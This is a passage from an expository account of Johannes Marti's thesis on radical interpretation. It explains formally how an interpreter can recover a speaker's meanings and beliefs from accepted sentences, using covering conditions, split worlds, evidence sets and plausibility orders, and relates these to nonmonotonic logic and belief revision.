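The remedy is to choose the worlds in advance and describe them in the interpreter's own language, as with w (rain and drops on the window), v (drops but no rain) and u (neither). The interpreter then has to connect the speaker's sentences with these worlds, which requires already knowing either what the sentences mean or what the speaker believes.

Suppose first that the interpreter knows the meanings and is looking for the belief set. A list is then interpretable if and only if it is closed under implication: whenever the accepted sentences together imply a sentence, given what they all mean, the speaker accepts that sentence too. To find a suitable belief set, the interpreter takes the worlds where all the accepted sentences are true:

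B = the intersection of I(φ) for all φ on the list.

If the speaker accepts only q, "There are raindrops on the window", then we get B = {w, v}. The belief set {v} would produce the same list if p and q were the only sentences. To find out whether the speaker believes it is dry, the interpreter would have to ask whether the speaker accepts ¬p.

Closure under implication is a stronger condition than being a theory. It requires an English speaker who accepts "It is raining" to accept q as well, because rain implies drops in this set of worlds. It also requires the speaker to accept any sentence that is true at every world, even if they accept nothing else. Marti's example is "The morning star is the evening star". Both names refer to Venus, so on a common view the sentence is true in every possible world, yet someone who has learned no astronomy may well not accept it.

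Whether this refutes the account depends on where meanings come from. If they depend only on the speaker's own behaviour, the interpreter can conclude that the sentence means something else for this speaker. But then the account should not have treated the meanings as known, since the interpreter's task was to find them. If meanings depend instead on outside facts, such as the causal history of a name or its use in the community, the interpreter can discover them independently. But a speaker who does not know those facts may violate the condition, so the account excludes plausible speakers. Marti therefore gives up the account.

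### Fixing the beliefs

Now suppose the interpreter knows the belief set and is looking for the meanings. The speaker is standing in heavy rain, so B = {w}, and accepts "Pui pui". By the acceptance principle, the sentence must be true at w, so it cannot mean that the weather is dry. Four possible meanings remain:

- {w}: it is raining
- {w, v}: there are drops on the window
- {w, u}: it is raining if and only if there are drops on the window
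- {w, v, u}: a tautology

In general, an accepted sentence can mean any proposition that contains B. If W has m worlds and B has n, this leaves 2^(m − n) of the 2^m propositions. The interpreter learns more from an accepted sentence when the speaker knows less. If the speaker could not tell whether it was raining, so that B = {w, v}, only two of the eight propositions would remain. A sentence the speaker does not accept could mean any of the other six. Observing the speaker in different situations can narrow the choice further.

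If the interpreter knows the logical words, the number of worlds in B restricts which lists are interpretable. If the interpreter doesn't know them, any list fits any non-empty belief set. Suppose the interpreter knows them, and the speaker accepts "The light is red or amber or green" but no shorter disjunction of these colours. Two worlds in B are not enough. At least one of the three colour sentences is true at each world, so we can pick a true one for each. The shorter disjunction of the sentences we picked is true at both worlds, so the speaker would have to accept it.

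Marti therefore calls a theory an *n-theory* if, whenever it contains a disjunction of finitely many sentences, it also contains a disjunction of at most n of them. When B has n worlds, with n at least 1, a consistent theory is interpretable if and only if it is an n-theory. If n = 1, the speaker must accept either p or ¬p for every sentence p, because they accept p ∨ ¬p. An infinite belief set imposes no such limit, as long as the simple sentences can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

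A speaker can easily violate this condition. Let the worlds be w1.6, w1.8 and w2.0, named after the height in metres of a man standing next to the speaker. The speaker can see that he is 1.8 metres tall, so B = {w1.8}. This is a borderline height, and the speaker understandably accepts neither "The man is tall" nor "The man is not tall". But one of these sentences must be true in w1.8, and since that is the only world in B, the speaker would have to accept that sentence.

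### Splitting worlds

The trouble is that B both represents what the speaker believes about the man's height and limits the number of ways the speaker can be undecided about sentences. Marti separates these two functions by copying worlds. A splitting of W is a new set of worlds W′ with a function f that maps each new world to the original it copies. Every original must have at least one copy. The listed facts, here the man's height, are the same at a copy as at its original, but different sentences may be true at different copies. The new belief set contains every copy of every world in B.

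In the example, it is enough to have two copies of w1.8:

| World in W′ | Height of the man | Is "The man is tall" true? | Is it in the new belief set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1.6 | 1.6 m | no | no |
| w1.8 | 1.8 m | no | yes |
| w1.8′ | 1.8 m | yes | yes |
| w2.0 | 2.0 m | yes | no |

The speaker still believes that the man is 1.8 metres tall, because the man has that height at both worlds in the belief set. But "The man is tall" is true at only one of them, so the speaker accepts neither the sentence nor its negation. Marti suggests that the two copies differ in what "tall" applies to, a view the thesis develops later.

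Splitting can also hide a mistake. Suppose the sentence means that it is raining, and the speaker is indoors and has no opinion on whether it is. The list is the same as before, so the same splitting fits it, but the interpreter has misunderstood the sentence because the worlds describe only heights. The worlds should also describe the weather, so that the belief set contains one rainy world and one dry world in which the man is 1.8 metres tall. Marti knows no good way to tell whether a speaker is using a vague word or the interpreter has left out a relevant fact.

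With splitting, the theorem is simple again. A list is interpretable with a given non-empty belief set B if and only if it is a consistent theory. To prove this, one can pair each world in B with every complete theory that contains the list, and each world outside B with any complete theory. Each pair is a copy of its original world, and the sentences in its theory are true at that copy. This reuses the earlier construction from the speaker's own sentences, but each copy inherits a description from its original, so the interpreter knows whether it is raining there.

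However, the condition is the same for every non-empty belief set. If the interpreter may split worlds, every consistent theory is compatible with any consistent beliefs the interpreter assigns. The speaker who accepts "Pui pui" in the rain might accept it in any weather, and a single list cannot rule this out.

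## What accepted sentences show when beliefs are known across many situations

The interpreter can rule this out by observing the speaker in other weather. In Marti's basic account of interpretation, the data therefore come from a set S of situations. For each situation s, the interpreter knows two things:

- a(s), the set of sentences the speaker accepts in s
- b(s), the speaker's belief set in s

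The interpreter then looks for a single meaning function I that fits all the situations at once, so that for every situation s and every sentence φ,

the speaker accepts φ in s if and only if b(s) ⊆ I(φ).

The meaning function is the same in every situation. If sentences could change their meanings between situations, the problem of the single list would recur in each one. "It is raining" expresses {w} wherever and whenever the speaker uses it, but it can still be true on one day and false on another, because Marti's worlds describe only the speaker's surroundings at the time.

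The formula does not depend on the actual weather. If Kurt mistakes water from the sprinkler for rain and the interpreter knows this, then b(s) = {w}, and his mistake is as good evidence about "Es regnet" as real rain would be.

### Rain and beach

Marti's main example has two situations. In the first, the speaker is standing in the rain with the belief set {w}. In the second, the speaker is sunbathing on a beach. They can see that it is not raining but have no idea whether there are drops on a window far away, so their belief set is {v, u}. Suppose the speaker accepts p in the rain but not on the beach. The rain leaves the same four meanings for p as it did for "Pui pui":

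| Meaning of p | In words | Would the speaker accept p on the beach? | Would the speaker accept ¬p on the beach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {w} | it is raining | no | yes |
| {w, v} | there are drops on the window | no | no |
| {w, u} | it is raining if and only if there are drops on the window | no | no |
| {w, v, u} | a tautology | yes | no |

The behaviour on the beach excludes the tautology and leaves three meanings. If the interpreter knows the word for "not" and finds that the speaker accepts ¬p on the beach, only {w} is left.

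An interpreter who does not know the word for "not" needs more situations. Suppose the speaker stands at the window just after the rain has stopped and sees drops still on it, so that b(s) = {v}. If they don't accept p there, p cannot mean {w, v}. Later the window has dried and b(s) = {u}. If they still don't accept p, p cannot mean {w, u} either.

### The covering condition

For unstructured sentences, Marti proves that some meaning function fits the speaker's behaviour and the given beliefs if and only if the behaviour meets the *simple covering condition*. Take any situation s and any set T of situations. If every world in the speaker's belief set in s also belongs to their belief set in at least one situation in T, then the speaker accepts in s every sentence that they accept throughout T. In symbols,

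if b(s) ⊆ ⋃ b(t), then ⋂ a(t) ⊆ a(s),

where the union and the intersection run over all t in T. For example, the belief set on the beach is {v, u}, which the belief sets {v} at the wet window and {u} at the dry window cover between them. A speaker who accepts a sentence at both windows must therefore accept it on the beach.

The condition is necessary. Suppose a meaning function I fits the behaviour, and the speaker accepts p in every situation in T. Then b(t) ⊆ I(p) for every t in T, so the union of these belief sets also lies within I(p). If b(s) lies within the union, then b(s) ⊆ I(p), and the speaker accepts p in s.

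To show that the condition is sufficient, we have to find a meaning function for any behaviour that meets it. Let p mean the union of the speaker's belief sets in all the situations where they accept p:

I(p) = ⋃ {b(t) : p ∈ a(t)}.

This function must generate exactly the sentences the speaker accepts.

1. If the speaker accepts p in s, then b(s) is one of the sets in the union. So b(s) ⊆ I(p), as the acceptance principle requires.
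2. If b(s) ⊆ I(p), let T be the set of all situations where the speaker accepts p. The belief sets in T cover b(s), and the speaker accepts p throughout T. By the covering condition, they also accept p in s.

The theorem holds whether or not the interpreter may split worlds. It also applies to a speaker with contradictory beliefs. If b(s) is empty, the empty set of situations covers it, so in s the speaker must accept every sentence.

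### When only one meaning fits

The union in this proof is the smallest meaning that fits, but it isn't always the right one. An English speaker accepts "It is raining" (p) and "There are raindrops on the window" (q) in the rain, and accepts neither on the beach. With only these two situations, the proof assigns {w} to both sentences, which is correct for p but wrong for q.

Marti does not prove a theorem about how much behaviour the interpreter needs to settle a meaning, but suggests looking for one. It would first define when two models count as alike, and then state which behaviours are rich enough that any two models that fit them are alike. For unstructured sentences and a fixed set of worlds, such a result is easy to obtain. Let A be the union of the belief sets in which the speaker accepts p. Every meaning that fits contains A. So A is the only one if and only if, for each world x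 outside A, there is a situation where

- the speaker does not accept p, and
- x is the only world in the speaker's belief set that lies outside A.

If there is such a situation, an interpreter who adds x to the meaning would wrongly predict that the speaker accepts p there. Otherwise, the interpreter can add x without changing any prediction.

At the wet window the speaker accepts q, so A grows to {w, v} for q. Now u is the only world outside A, and so the only world in the belief set {v, u} outside A. The speaker's behaviour on the beach therefore excludes u, and q can mean only that there are drops on the window. The same three situations leave two possible meanings for p, {w} and {w, u}, and the interpreter needs the speaker's response at the dry window to choose between them.

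### Speakers who break the condition

Suppose the speaker accepts "Ling ne ling" at the wet window and at the dry window but not on the beach. No meaning function fits this pattern, because the sentence would have to be true at v and at u, and then the speaker would accept it on the beach as well.

To understand such cases better, Marti divides the covering condition into two simpler ones:

- *Exact covering*: if b(s) is exactly the union of the belief sets in T, the speaker accepts in s every sentence they accept throughout T.
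- *Monotonicity*: if b(s) ⊆ b(t), the speaker accepts in s every sentence they accept in t.

Monotonicity means that a speaker who has all the beliefs they had in another situation, and perhaps more, still accepts everything they accepted there. The simple covering condition implies both monotonicity and exact covering. The converse holds if, for any non-empty set of situations, there is a situation in which the speaker's belief set is the union of their belief sets in those situations. The speaker then accepts the sentence in this combined situation by exact covering, and therefore in s by monotonicity.

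Marti admits that real observations are unlikely to include all these wider situations, and without them the two simpler conditions can miss a violation. Suppose the speaker looks at a wet window at night and cannot tell whether it is still raining, so b(s) = {w, v}. On another occasion someone has just wiped the window, and the speaker knows that any drops on it come from rain that is still falling, so b(s) = {w, u}. If they accept p in both situations, p must be true at all three worlds, so they should accept it on the beach too. A speaker who doesn't accept it there violates the simple covering condition but meets both of the simpler conditions, because none of the three belief sets contains another or is the union of the other two.

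Marti considers exact covering quite plausible and monotonicity an obvious consequence of tying acceptance to belief, and finds no convincing counterexample to either. Yet some ordinary English sentences seem to violate them. A speaker will accept "I know whether there are drops on the window" at either window but not on the beach, which is the same pattern as "Ling ne ling". A speaker on the beach may accept "There might be drops on the window" but stop accepting it after learning more at the dry window, which violates monotonicity.

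Both sentences are about the speaker's information, which the three worlds leave out. If the interpreter distinguishes worlds where the speaker knows the state of the window from worlds where the speaker does not, the belief sets at the two windows no longer cover the belief set on the beach, and the sentences can have ordinary meanings. But Marti deliberately leaves out beliefs about one's own beliefs, and mentions theories of meaning for words like "might" only as a possible extension. So the conditions are plausible only for sentences about facts that the worlds describe.

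### When the interpreter knows the logical words

Suppose the interpreter also knows the words for "not", "and", "or" and "if". The interpreter can then combine sentences accepted in different situations. For example, an English speaker accepts q at the wet window at night, where b(s) = {w, v}, and accepts q → p at the freshly wiped window, where b(s) = {w, u}. The world w belongs to both belief sets, so q and q → p are both true at w, and so is p. A speaker standing in the rain, with the belief set {w}, must therefore accept p. The interpreter can predict this without knowing what p and q mean.

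The general condition uses finite groups of situations. For a group G, let b(G) be the set of worlds that belong to the speaker's belief set in every situation in G. Let a⁺(G) contain every sentence the speaker accepts in any situation in G, together with all the logical consequences of these sentences. The *conjunctive covering condition* is that, for any situation s and any collection of groups,

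if b(s) ⊆ ⋃ b(G), then ⋂ a⁺(G) ⊆ a(s),

where G runs over the groups in the collection. If each world the speaker considers possible in s belongs to b(G) for some group, the speaker accepts in s whatever follows from the sentences of every group. With s itself as the only group, this is the old requirement that a(s) must be a theory.

The *conjunctive consistency condition* requires a⁺(G) to be consistent whenever b(G) contains at least one world. A speaker who accepts p at the wet window at night and ¬p at the freshly wiped window violates it, because p would have to be both true and false at w.

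Marti proves that if the interpreter may split worlds, behaviour is interpretable with the given beliefs if and only if it meets both conditions. The proof that they are sufficient again pairs worlds with complete theories:

1. Pair a world x with a complete theory Σ if Σ contains every sentence the speaker accepts in any situation where x belongs to their belief set. These pairs are the new worlds, and each is a copy of its x.
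2. Let p be true at a pair if its theory contains p. The same then holds for compound sentences.
3. In each situation s, let the new belief set contain all the pairs whose world belongs to b(s).

If the speaker accepts φ in s, then every theory paired with a world in b(s) contains φ. So φ is true throughout the new belief set, and the model generates φ.

Now suppose φ is true throughout the new belief set. For each world x in b(s), φ must follow from the sentences the speaker accepts in situations where x belongs to their belief set. Otherwise, by Lindenbaum's lemma, some complete theory would contain all those sentences but not φ, and pairing x with that theory would give a point in the new belief set where φ is false. Any logical consequence follows from finitely many premises, so finitely many of these situations are enough for each x. This gives one finite group of situations for each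 world in b(s), and together the groups cover b(s). By the conjunctive covering condition, the speaker accepts φ in s.

The consistency condition guarantees that each world has at least one copy. Without it, the sentences associated with a world might contradict each other, and then no complete theory could contain them all.

In the rain-and-beach example, suppose p is the only simple sentence. Then there are two complete theories, one containing p and the other ¬p. If the speaker accepts p in the rain and ¬p on the beach, the construction pairs w with the first theory, and v and u with the second. This gives three pairs and no extra copies, and p means that it is raining.

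If the speaker accepts neither p nor ¬p on the beach, v and u are each paired with both theories. Under the construction, p is then vague at v and u, just as "tall" is vague for the man who is 1.8 metres tall. But {w, v} and {w, u} also fit this speaker without copying, since p would then be true at one of the two worlds and false at the other. Splitting lets the interpreter fit more speakers, but it also adds interpretations on which p is vague for a speaker who may only be unsure about the window.

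Marti has no general theorem for interpretation without splitting. One partial result adds the condition that a(s) is an n-theory whenever b(s) contains n worlds. However, the proof that the conditions are sufficient assumes that the family of the speaker's belief sets is closed under complements and arbitrary intersections. Marti considers these assumptions quite implausible.

### What the theorems are for

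In the concluding chapter, Marti presents the theorems as a foundation for the logic of belief, comparable to the one decision theory's theorems give probability. Marti's theorems connect belief, a theoretical notion, with something more observable. Marti does not expect logicians of belief to need these theorems in their usual work, where they can take the meanings of sentences for granted.

The theorems might also change how people think about formal semantics, the mathematical study of meaning in natural languages. Semanticists usually describe their task as assigning meanings to sentences, but it is hard to say when an assignment is correct because meaning is a theoretical notion. Marti proposes that semantics is about linguistic behaviour, and that semanticists should judge a theory by how well it represents what speakers do.

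The basic account supports this proposal better than it supports the claim about belief, because it connects meanings with acceptance but takes the speaker's beliefs as given instead of deriving them from what the speaker says.

Marti also outlines an account in which speakers interpret each other, and points out a difficulty. An interpreter learns a language by observing a speaker in many situations, but communication is most useful when the speaker describes a situation the hearer has never been in. Marti suggests that hearers may need some prior expectations about what other people's words mean.

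The MaRDI portal's incomplete list *Johannes Marti*, which runs to December 2025, contains no later title on radical interpretation and no journal version of these theorems. According to the University of Zurich's page *Johannes Marti*, Marti now works mainly on applications of logic to database theory. Some later papers cover related subjects. *Choice Structures in Games* (Galeazzi and Marti, 2023) represents the players of a game by hierarchies of choice functions instead of probabilistic beliefs, which extends the decision-theoretic side of the analogy. *Conditional Logic is Complete for Convexity in the Plane* (2020) gives a geometrical interpretation of a logic of conditionals related to the one Marti uses for more elaborate models of belief.

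Published discussion of the thesis is hard to find. The closest criticism is Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's argument that decision theory's representation theorems cannot support radical interpretation from physical facts alone. Marti's theorems do not answer this criticism, because they start from acceptance and belief, which are not physical data. But the criticism does not refute the theorems either, since Marti never claims to start from physical facts.

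### What the interpreter has to know already

The account holds meanings fixed across situations, so it is unsuitable for people who are still learning a language. Suppose a learner at first accepts "Pui pui" whenever water falls from above, and later only when it rains. The learner has the same beliefs under a sprinkler in March and in June, but accepts the sentence only in March. This violates monotonicity, which requires the same accepted sentences wherever the belief sets are the same.

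The interpreter could divide the record into two periods and interpret each separately. But an interpreter free to divide it anywhere could end up with a separate meaning function for every situation. Marti concludes that a theory of changing meanings would have to explain when meanings change and how new beliefs can change them, and leaves this for further work.

The conditions also depend heavily on the beliefs the interpreter starts with. Marti repeatedly responds to possible counterexamples by saying that a violation would more likely show that the interpreter had assigned the wrong beliefs than that the account was too restrictive. This is reasonable if other evidence suggests that the interpreter made this mistake. For example, someone who does not accept "Pui pui" in a shower of rain but is looking around for the sprinkler probably does not believe it is raining.

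Without such evidence, though, this response can protect the account from almost any counterexample. Suppose the interpreter can choose the beliefs freely. The interpreter can then assign a different world to each situation and let the speaker's belief set in that situation contain only that world. The belief sets then don't overlap, so a set of situations can cover s only if it includes s. Any behaviour with unstructured sentences therefore meets the simple covering condition. If the interpreter knows the logical words, the only remaining requirement is that the sentences accepted in each situation form a consistent theory.

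Decision theorists face a similar problem when they redescribe the consequences of a choice so that it no longer violates an axiom. Marti concludes that the basic account can interpret any behaviour a speaker could plausibly show, apart from logical errors. This conclusion is only as strong as the independent evidence about the speaker's beliefs.

Marti acknowledges that a radical interpreter could not know all of a speaker's beliefs in advance. When the speaker looks at the wet window at night, an observer can tell that they see the drops but not whether they conclude that it is raining. Their belief set is {w} if they do and {w, v} if they don't. If they then say "Pui pui", the sentence could mean that it is raining in the first case but not in the second.

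## What can be recovered when only the speaker's perceptual evidence is known

An observer who does not know all of a speaker's beliefs may still know what the speaker perceives. Marti therefore replaces the belief function b with an *evidence function* e. For each situation s, e(s) is the set of worlds compatible with everything the speaker perceives in s. When the speaker looks at the wet window at night, e(s) = {w, v}, because the speaker can see the drops but cannot see outside.

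The speaker believes whatever they perceive, so b(s) ⊆ e(s), but the belief set may be smaller than the evidence set. At the window, the belief set could be {w} or {w, v}, or {v} if the speaker assumes dry weather until they see otherwise. The interpreter has to infer both the belief set and the meanings from the same accepted sentences, so they need a rule that leads from evidence to belief.

### Fixed prior beliefs

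The simplest rule is that the speaker brings some beliefs to every situation and adds them to what they perceive there. Let U be the set of worlds where all these prior beliefs are true. Then

b(s) = U ∩ e(s),

and the interpreter looks for a set U and a meaning function I that together fit the behaviour.

Suppose the interpreter knows the word for "not" and observes the speaker twice. At night the evidence is {w, v} and the speaker accepts p. On the beach the evidence is {v, u} and they accept ¬p. The evidence allows v both times, so if v were in U, it would belong to both belief sets, and p would be both true and false at v. The speaker must therefore have ruled v out beforehand, which means they believe that there are never drops on the window without rain. U must contain both w and u, because otherwise the speaker would have an empty belief set in one of the situations and accept every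 sentence. So U = {w, u}, and the interpreter has discovered one of the speaker's general beliefs without first knowing what p means.

It also follows that p is true at w and false at u. Whether it is true at v remains open, so p could mean that it is raining or that there are drops on the window. A speaker who is certain that the two go together never shows which of them a sentence is about.

The word for "not" is essential here. If the interpreter knew only that the speaker accepts p at night and does not accept it on the beach, they could suppose that p means there are drops and that the speaker believes only what the speaker sees. Marti proves that, with unstructured sentences, if some prior beliefs fit the behaviour, so does having none. The requirement is then the simple covering condition with e in place of b.

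When the interpreter knows the logical words and may split worlds, behaviour fits some prior-belief model if and only if it meets the conjunctive covering condition relative to e. The conjunctive consistency condition is no longer necessary. The speaker at night and on the beach violates it, because both evidence sets contain v while p and ¬p contradict each other. This violation reveals the prior belief.

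### A speaker who looks again

Suppose the speaker who accepts p at night wants to go out, and so goes right up to the glass. They see that the rain has just stopped, although the drops are still there. Their evidence is now {v}, and they accept ¬p instead of p. Anyone who took the drops for a sign of rain might change their mind in this way.

No prior-belief model fits this speaker. Since v is compatible with the evidence both times, v again cannot belong to U. But v is the only world compatible with what the speaker sees close up, so U ∩ {v} is empty and the speaker would have to accept every sentence, whereas real people in this position change their minds.

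In a prior-belief model, more evidence can only add beliefs. Behaviour must therefore satisfy monotonicity relative to evidence, so the speaker can never stop accepting a sentence because they have seen more. Monotonicity was plausible when the interpreter knew all the speaker's beliefs, because a speaker who stopped accepting a sentence would also have lost a belief. It is implausible for evidence, because people draw conclusions that go beyond their evidence and withdraw them when they learn more.

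### Ranking the worlds

Marti's solution is to replace U with a plausibility order ≤ on the worlds. If x ≤ y, the speaker considers x at least as plausible as y whenever their evidence allows both. If y ≤ x does not hold as well, x is strictly more plausible. The speaker believes what is true in the most plausible worlds that the evidence allows:

b(s) = Min(e(s)),

where Min(X) contains each world in X to which no other world in X is strictly preferable in plausibility. The order must be reflexive and transitive, and it must not contain an endless sequence of ever more plausible worlds, or the evidence might leave no most plausible world to believe in. It need not compare every pair of worlds.

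Suppose the speaker considers w more plausible than v and does not rank u against either. If p means that it is raining, so that I(p) = {w}, the model gives:

| Situation | Evidence | Belief set | Sentence accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the window at night | {w, v} | {w} | p |
| close to the glass | {v} | {v} | ¬p |
| on the beach | {v, u} | {v, u} | ¬p |

At night the speaker does not permanently rule out v, so they can still believe in it when they see that the rain has stopped.

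The interpreter does not have to guess this ranking. If each world has only one copy, the behaviour at the window forces it:

1. Close to the glass, v is the only world the evidence allows, so the belief set is {v}. The speaker accepts ¬p, so p is false at v.
2. At night the speaker accepts p, so p is true throughout the belief set, and v cannot belong to it.
3. The evidence at night allows only w and v. So v can be missing from the belief set only if w is strictly more plausible. The belief set is then {w}, and p is true at w.

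With several copies of each world, the same argument shows that some copy of w is more plausible than every copy of v. The interpreter can find out whether p is true at u by waiting for dry weather and a dry window. If the speaker accepts ¬p then too, p can only mean that it is raining.

Other speakers may use p in the same way but draw different conclusions from the drops. Consider three people who all accept p when they see that it is raining and ¬p when they see that it has stopped:

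| Accepted at night | Belief set at night | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| p | {w} | w is more plausible than v |
| neither p nor ¬p | {w, v} | neither world is more plausible |
| ¬p | {v} | v is more plausible than w |

This flexibility has a cost. From the speaker's behaviour at night and on the beach, without the closer look, a prior-belief model allows the interpreter to conclude that the speaker has ruled v out. With plausibility orders, the same behaviour has two quite different explanations:

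| Meaning of p | Ranking | Belief at night | Belief on the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is raining | w above v | it is raining | it is dry; no view about the drops |
| there are drops on the window | u above v | there are drops; no view about rain | it is dry and so is the window |

Either p is about rain and the speaker infers rain from drops on the window, or p is about the drops and the speaker infers a dry window from dry weather. As with "Pui pui", the interpreter can change the meaning they assign if they also change the beliefs they attribute to the speaker. The closer look distinguishes the two interpretations, because a speaker for whom p is about drops will go on accepting it after the rain has stopped.

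Marti thinks that sufficiently rich behaviour makes the order reasonably determinate, and considers this account probably the most balanced in the thesis. But no theorem supports the claim about determinacy, and the behaviour has to be rich in the right way. For example, if no situation provides evidence that allows both w and u, the interpreter may never learn how the speaker ranks them.

### The theorem for unstructured sentences

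If the interpreter does not know the logical words, the speaker's behaviour fits some plausibility order and meaning function if and only if it meets the exact covering condition, with evidence sets in place of belief sets. The interpreter may split worlds.

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose that the evidence sets e(t), for the situations t in T, exactly cover e(s), and let x be a most plausible world in e(s). Then x belongs to some e(t). Since this e(t) lies within e(s), it contains no world more plausible than x. Hence x belongs to the belief set in t, and every sentence the speaker accepts in t is true at x. The argument fails if e(t) extends beyond e(s), because the extra worlds might be more plausible. This happens in the window example, where the evidence at night includes w and the evidence close up does not.

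Marti proves the converse with a theorem from conditional logic, but for unstructured sentences a direct construction is enough:

1. Give every world a copy at which all sentences are true.
2. Take any situation s and any sentence p that the speaker does not accept there. Then e(s) contains a world x with the following property: if the evidence in some situation allows x and lies within e(s), the speaker does not accept p in that situation. (If there were no such x, the evidence sets of situations where the speaker accepts p would cover e(s) exactly, and the speaker would accept p in s.) Give x another copy, at which p is the only false sentence.
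3. Make this copy less plausible than the all-true copies of the worlds outside e(s), and rank it against nothing else.

In s, the evidence allows nothing more plausible than the new copy of x, so the model correctly predicts that the speaker does not accept p. In a situation t where the speaker does accept p, if e(t) contains x, it also contains some world outside e(s), by the choice of x. The all-true copy of that world is more plausible than the new copy of x, where p is false, so the new copy does not affect the speaker's beliefs in t.

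Models built this way are contrived, because nearly every sentence is true at nearly every copy. They show that exact covering is enough for some interpretation to exist, but we would not expect them to show what a speaker means.

### When the interpreter knows the logical words

For a language with "not", "and", "or" and "if", the condition has to take account of what follows from sentences accepted in different situations. Suppose x is one of the most plausible worlds in a set X. Then x is also one of the most plausible worlds in any smaller set that contains it. So if the evidence in some situation contains x and lies within X, every sentence the speaker accepts there is true at x. Marti uses this to define two notions:

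- A world x is *potentially φ* in X if φ follows from the sentences the speaker accepts in finitely many situations, and the evidence set in each of these situations contains x and lies within X.
- A world is *implausible* in X if it is potentially a contradiction in X. It then can't be one of the most plausible worlds in X.

For the speaker who looks again, the results are:

| World | X | Situations to consider | Accepted there | Result |
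|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | {w, v} | night | p | potentially p |
| v | {w, v} | night, close up | p, ¬p | implausible |
| v | {v} | close up | ¬p | potentially ¬p |

So v is implausible when w is also possible, but not on its own.

Behaviour fits some plausibility order and meaning function if and only if it meets the *plausibility covering condition*. This requires the speaker to accept φ in s whenever there is a set X such that

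- X contains e(s),
- every world in X outside e(s) is implausible in X, and
- every world in e(s) is potentially φ in X.

As before, the interpreter may split worlds. The model may also leave out some worlds. Marti allows this because the theorem would otherwise also need a consistency condition.

The condition allows the interpreter to make predictions. Suppose the speaker goes up to the glass on another night and sees that it is raining, so that e(s) = {w}. Let X be {w, v}. The only world outside e(s) is v, which is implausible in X, and w is potentially p in X. The speaker must therefore accept p, even if the interpreter has never seen them in the rain before. An interpreter using monotonicity would make the same prediction, but would also wrongly predict that the speaker accepts p after the rain has stopped. The plausibility covering condition does not imply this, because w is then outside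 the evidence set and is not implausible in X.

The same reasoning shows that the condition is necessary. Let x be a most plausible world in e(s). If X contained anything more plausible than x, then one of the most plausible worlds in X would also be more plausible than x. That world would not be implausible in X, so it would have to lie in e(s). But nothing in e(s) is more plausible than x, so x is one of the most plausible worlds in X. Since x is potentially φ there, φ is true at x.

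The converse relies on conditionals of the form "if A, then C", which hold in an order when all the most plausible A-worlds are C-worlds. In outline, Marti's proof runs as follows:

1. Pair every world with every complete theory, and let a sentence be true at a pair if the theory contains it.
2. For each sentence φ that the speaker accepts in a situation t, write down the conditional "if the evidence is e(t), then φ".
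3. Find an order, on further copies of these pairs, in which the only conditionals that hold are those that follow from the list by certain rules of inference. A completeness theorem from joint work with the logician Riccardo Pinosio guarantees that there is one.
4. The resulting model generates every sentence the speaker accepts. If it also generates some other sentence φ in s, then "if the evidence is e(s), then φ" follows from part of the list. Let X be the union of the evidence sets in that part. Unless φ is a tautology, this X meets the three requirements above, so by the covering condition the speaker accepts φ in s after all. (For a tautology, X = e(s) does the same job.)

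Speakers must still be logically perfect. Taking X = e(s) shows that the sentences accepted in any one situation form a theory.

### Belief revision and default reasoning

Logicians were already studying reasoning in which new information can overturn old conclusions. Someone who learns that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety flies, and will withdraw this conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. In 1990, Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, examined relations of the form "if α, normally β". They proved that such a relation satisfies a set of rules called System P if and only if some order on worlds, or on copies of worlds, generates it in the way described above. Several of their rules have counterparts in the theory of interpretation:

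| Rules in System P | What they require | Counterpart for a speaker |
|---|---|---|
| And, Right Weakening | the normal conclusions from α include everything that follows from them | the accepted sentences form a theory |
| Or | a normal conclusion from α and from β is also one from "α or β" | exact covering |
| Cautious Monotonicity | learning something one already expected does not overturn other conclusions | accepting p on seeing the expected rain |

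Kraus and colleagues defend Cautious Monotonicity with a racing example. If you expect rain tonight and expect the horse Fireball to win tomorrow, you should still expect Fireball to win after it rains.

Similar theorems exist for belief revision, the study of how to change a set of beliefs to accommodate new information. Grove (1988), in *Two modellings for theory change*, places the worlds compatible with a person's current beliefs at the center of a series of nested spheres. A person who learns α comes to believe whatever is true at every α-world in the smallest sphere that contains one. According to Grove's theorem, a way of revising beliefs satisfies the standard postulates of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson if and only if such spheres can generate it. *On An Error In Grove's Proof* points out a mistake in the argument that the spheres satisfy the postulates, and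 gives two ways to repair it.

All these theorems assume that the language is already understood. Kraus and colleagues, for example, begin with a set of sentences, a set of worlds and a relation that determines which sentences are true at which worlds. An interpreter who observes the speaker at night knows the "if" part of the corresponding conditional, the evidence {w, v}, but doesn't know what the sentence p in the "then" part means. Marti suggests reading the older results as representation theorems for an interpreter who already knows what the speaker's sentences mean.

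*Conditional Logic is Complete for Convexity in the Plane* notes that the rules for conditionals resemble the conditions in decision theory under which a preference ordering can explain someone's choices from different menus. A speaker selects the most plausible of the worlds compatible with the evidence, much as a person chooses the options they most prefer from a menu.

Grove's spheres are nested, so they rank any two worlds, though they allow ties. Lehmann and Magidor, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, prove that ranked orders of this kind generate exactly the "rational" relations, a narrower class than those that satisfy System P. Marti found no concise condition for such orders when the interpreter has to discover the meanings. Requiring a ranked order excludes some believable speakers. Suppose someone considers w more plausible than v but has no view on how u compares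 with either. In a ranked order, u would be tied with both, so w and v would also be tied.

Splitting a world into copies also has a new use here. Suppose a speaker in a windowless cellar, with no evidence about the weather, believes that the window is wet if and only if it is raining. At night, when they see drops on the window, they are not sure whether it is raining. On the beach, when they see that it is not raining, they are not sure whether the window is dry. Let w be the world where it is raining and the window is wet, u the world where it is not raining and the window is dry, and v the world where it is not raining but the window is wet. The speaker's belief set in the cellar leaves out v, so w or u must be more plausible than v. But if w is, v is also left out at night, and if u is, v is also left out on the beach. Two copies of v solve this, one less plausible than w only and the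 other less plausible than u only. Both are left out in the cellar, but one remains at night and the other on the beach. Unlike the copies for the vague word "tall", these need not differ in which sentences are true. Kraus and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show why one world may have to occupy several places in an order.

Kraus and colleagues also describe reading "if α, normally β" to mean that if α is *all I know*, it is sensible to suppose β. The Or rule fails on this reading, which is uncomfortably close to how Marti uses evidence. "I know whether there are drops on the window" violates exact covering here, as it did in the basic account. Kraus and colleagues would make the hidden reference to knowledge explicit, and the interpreter can do much the same by including the speaker's knowledge in the worlds.

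### Whether the interpreter can know what the speaker perceives

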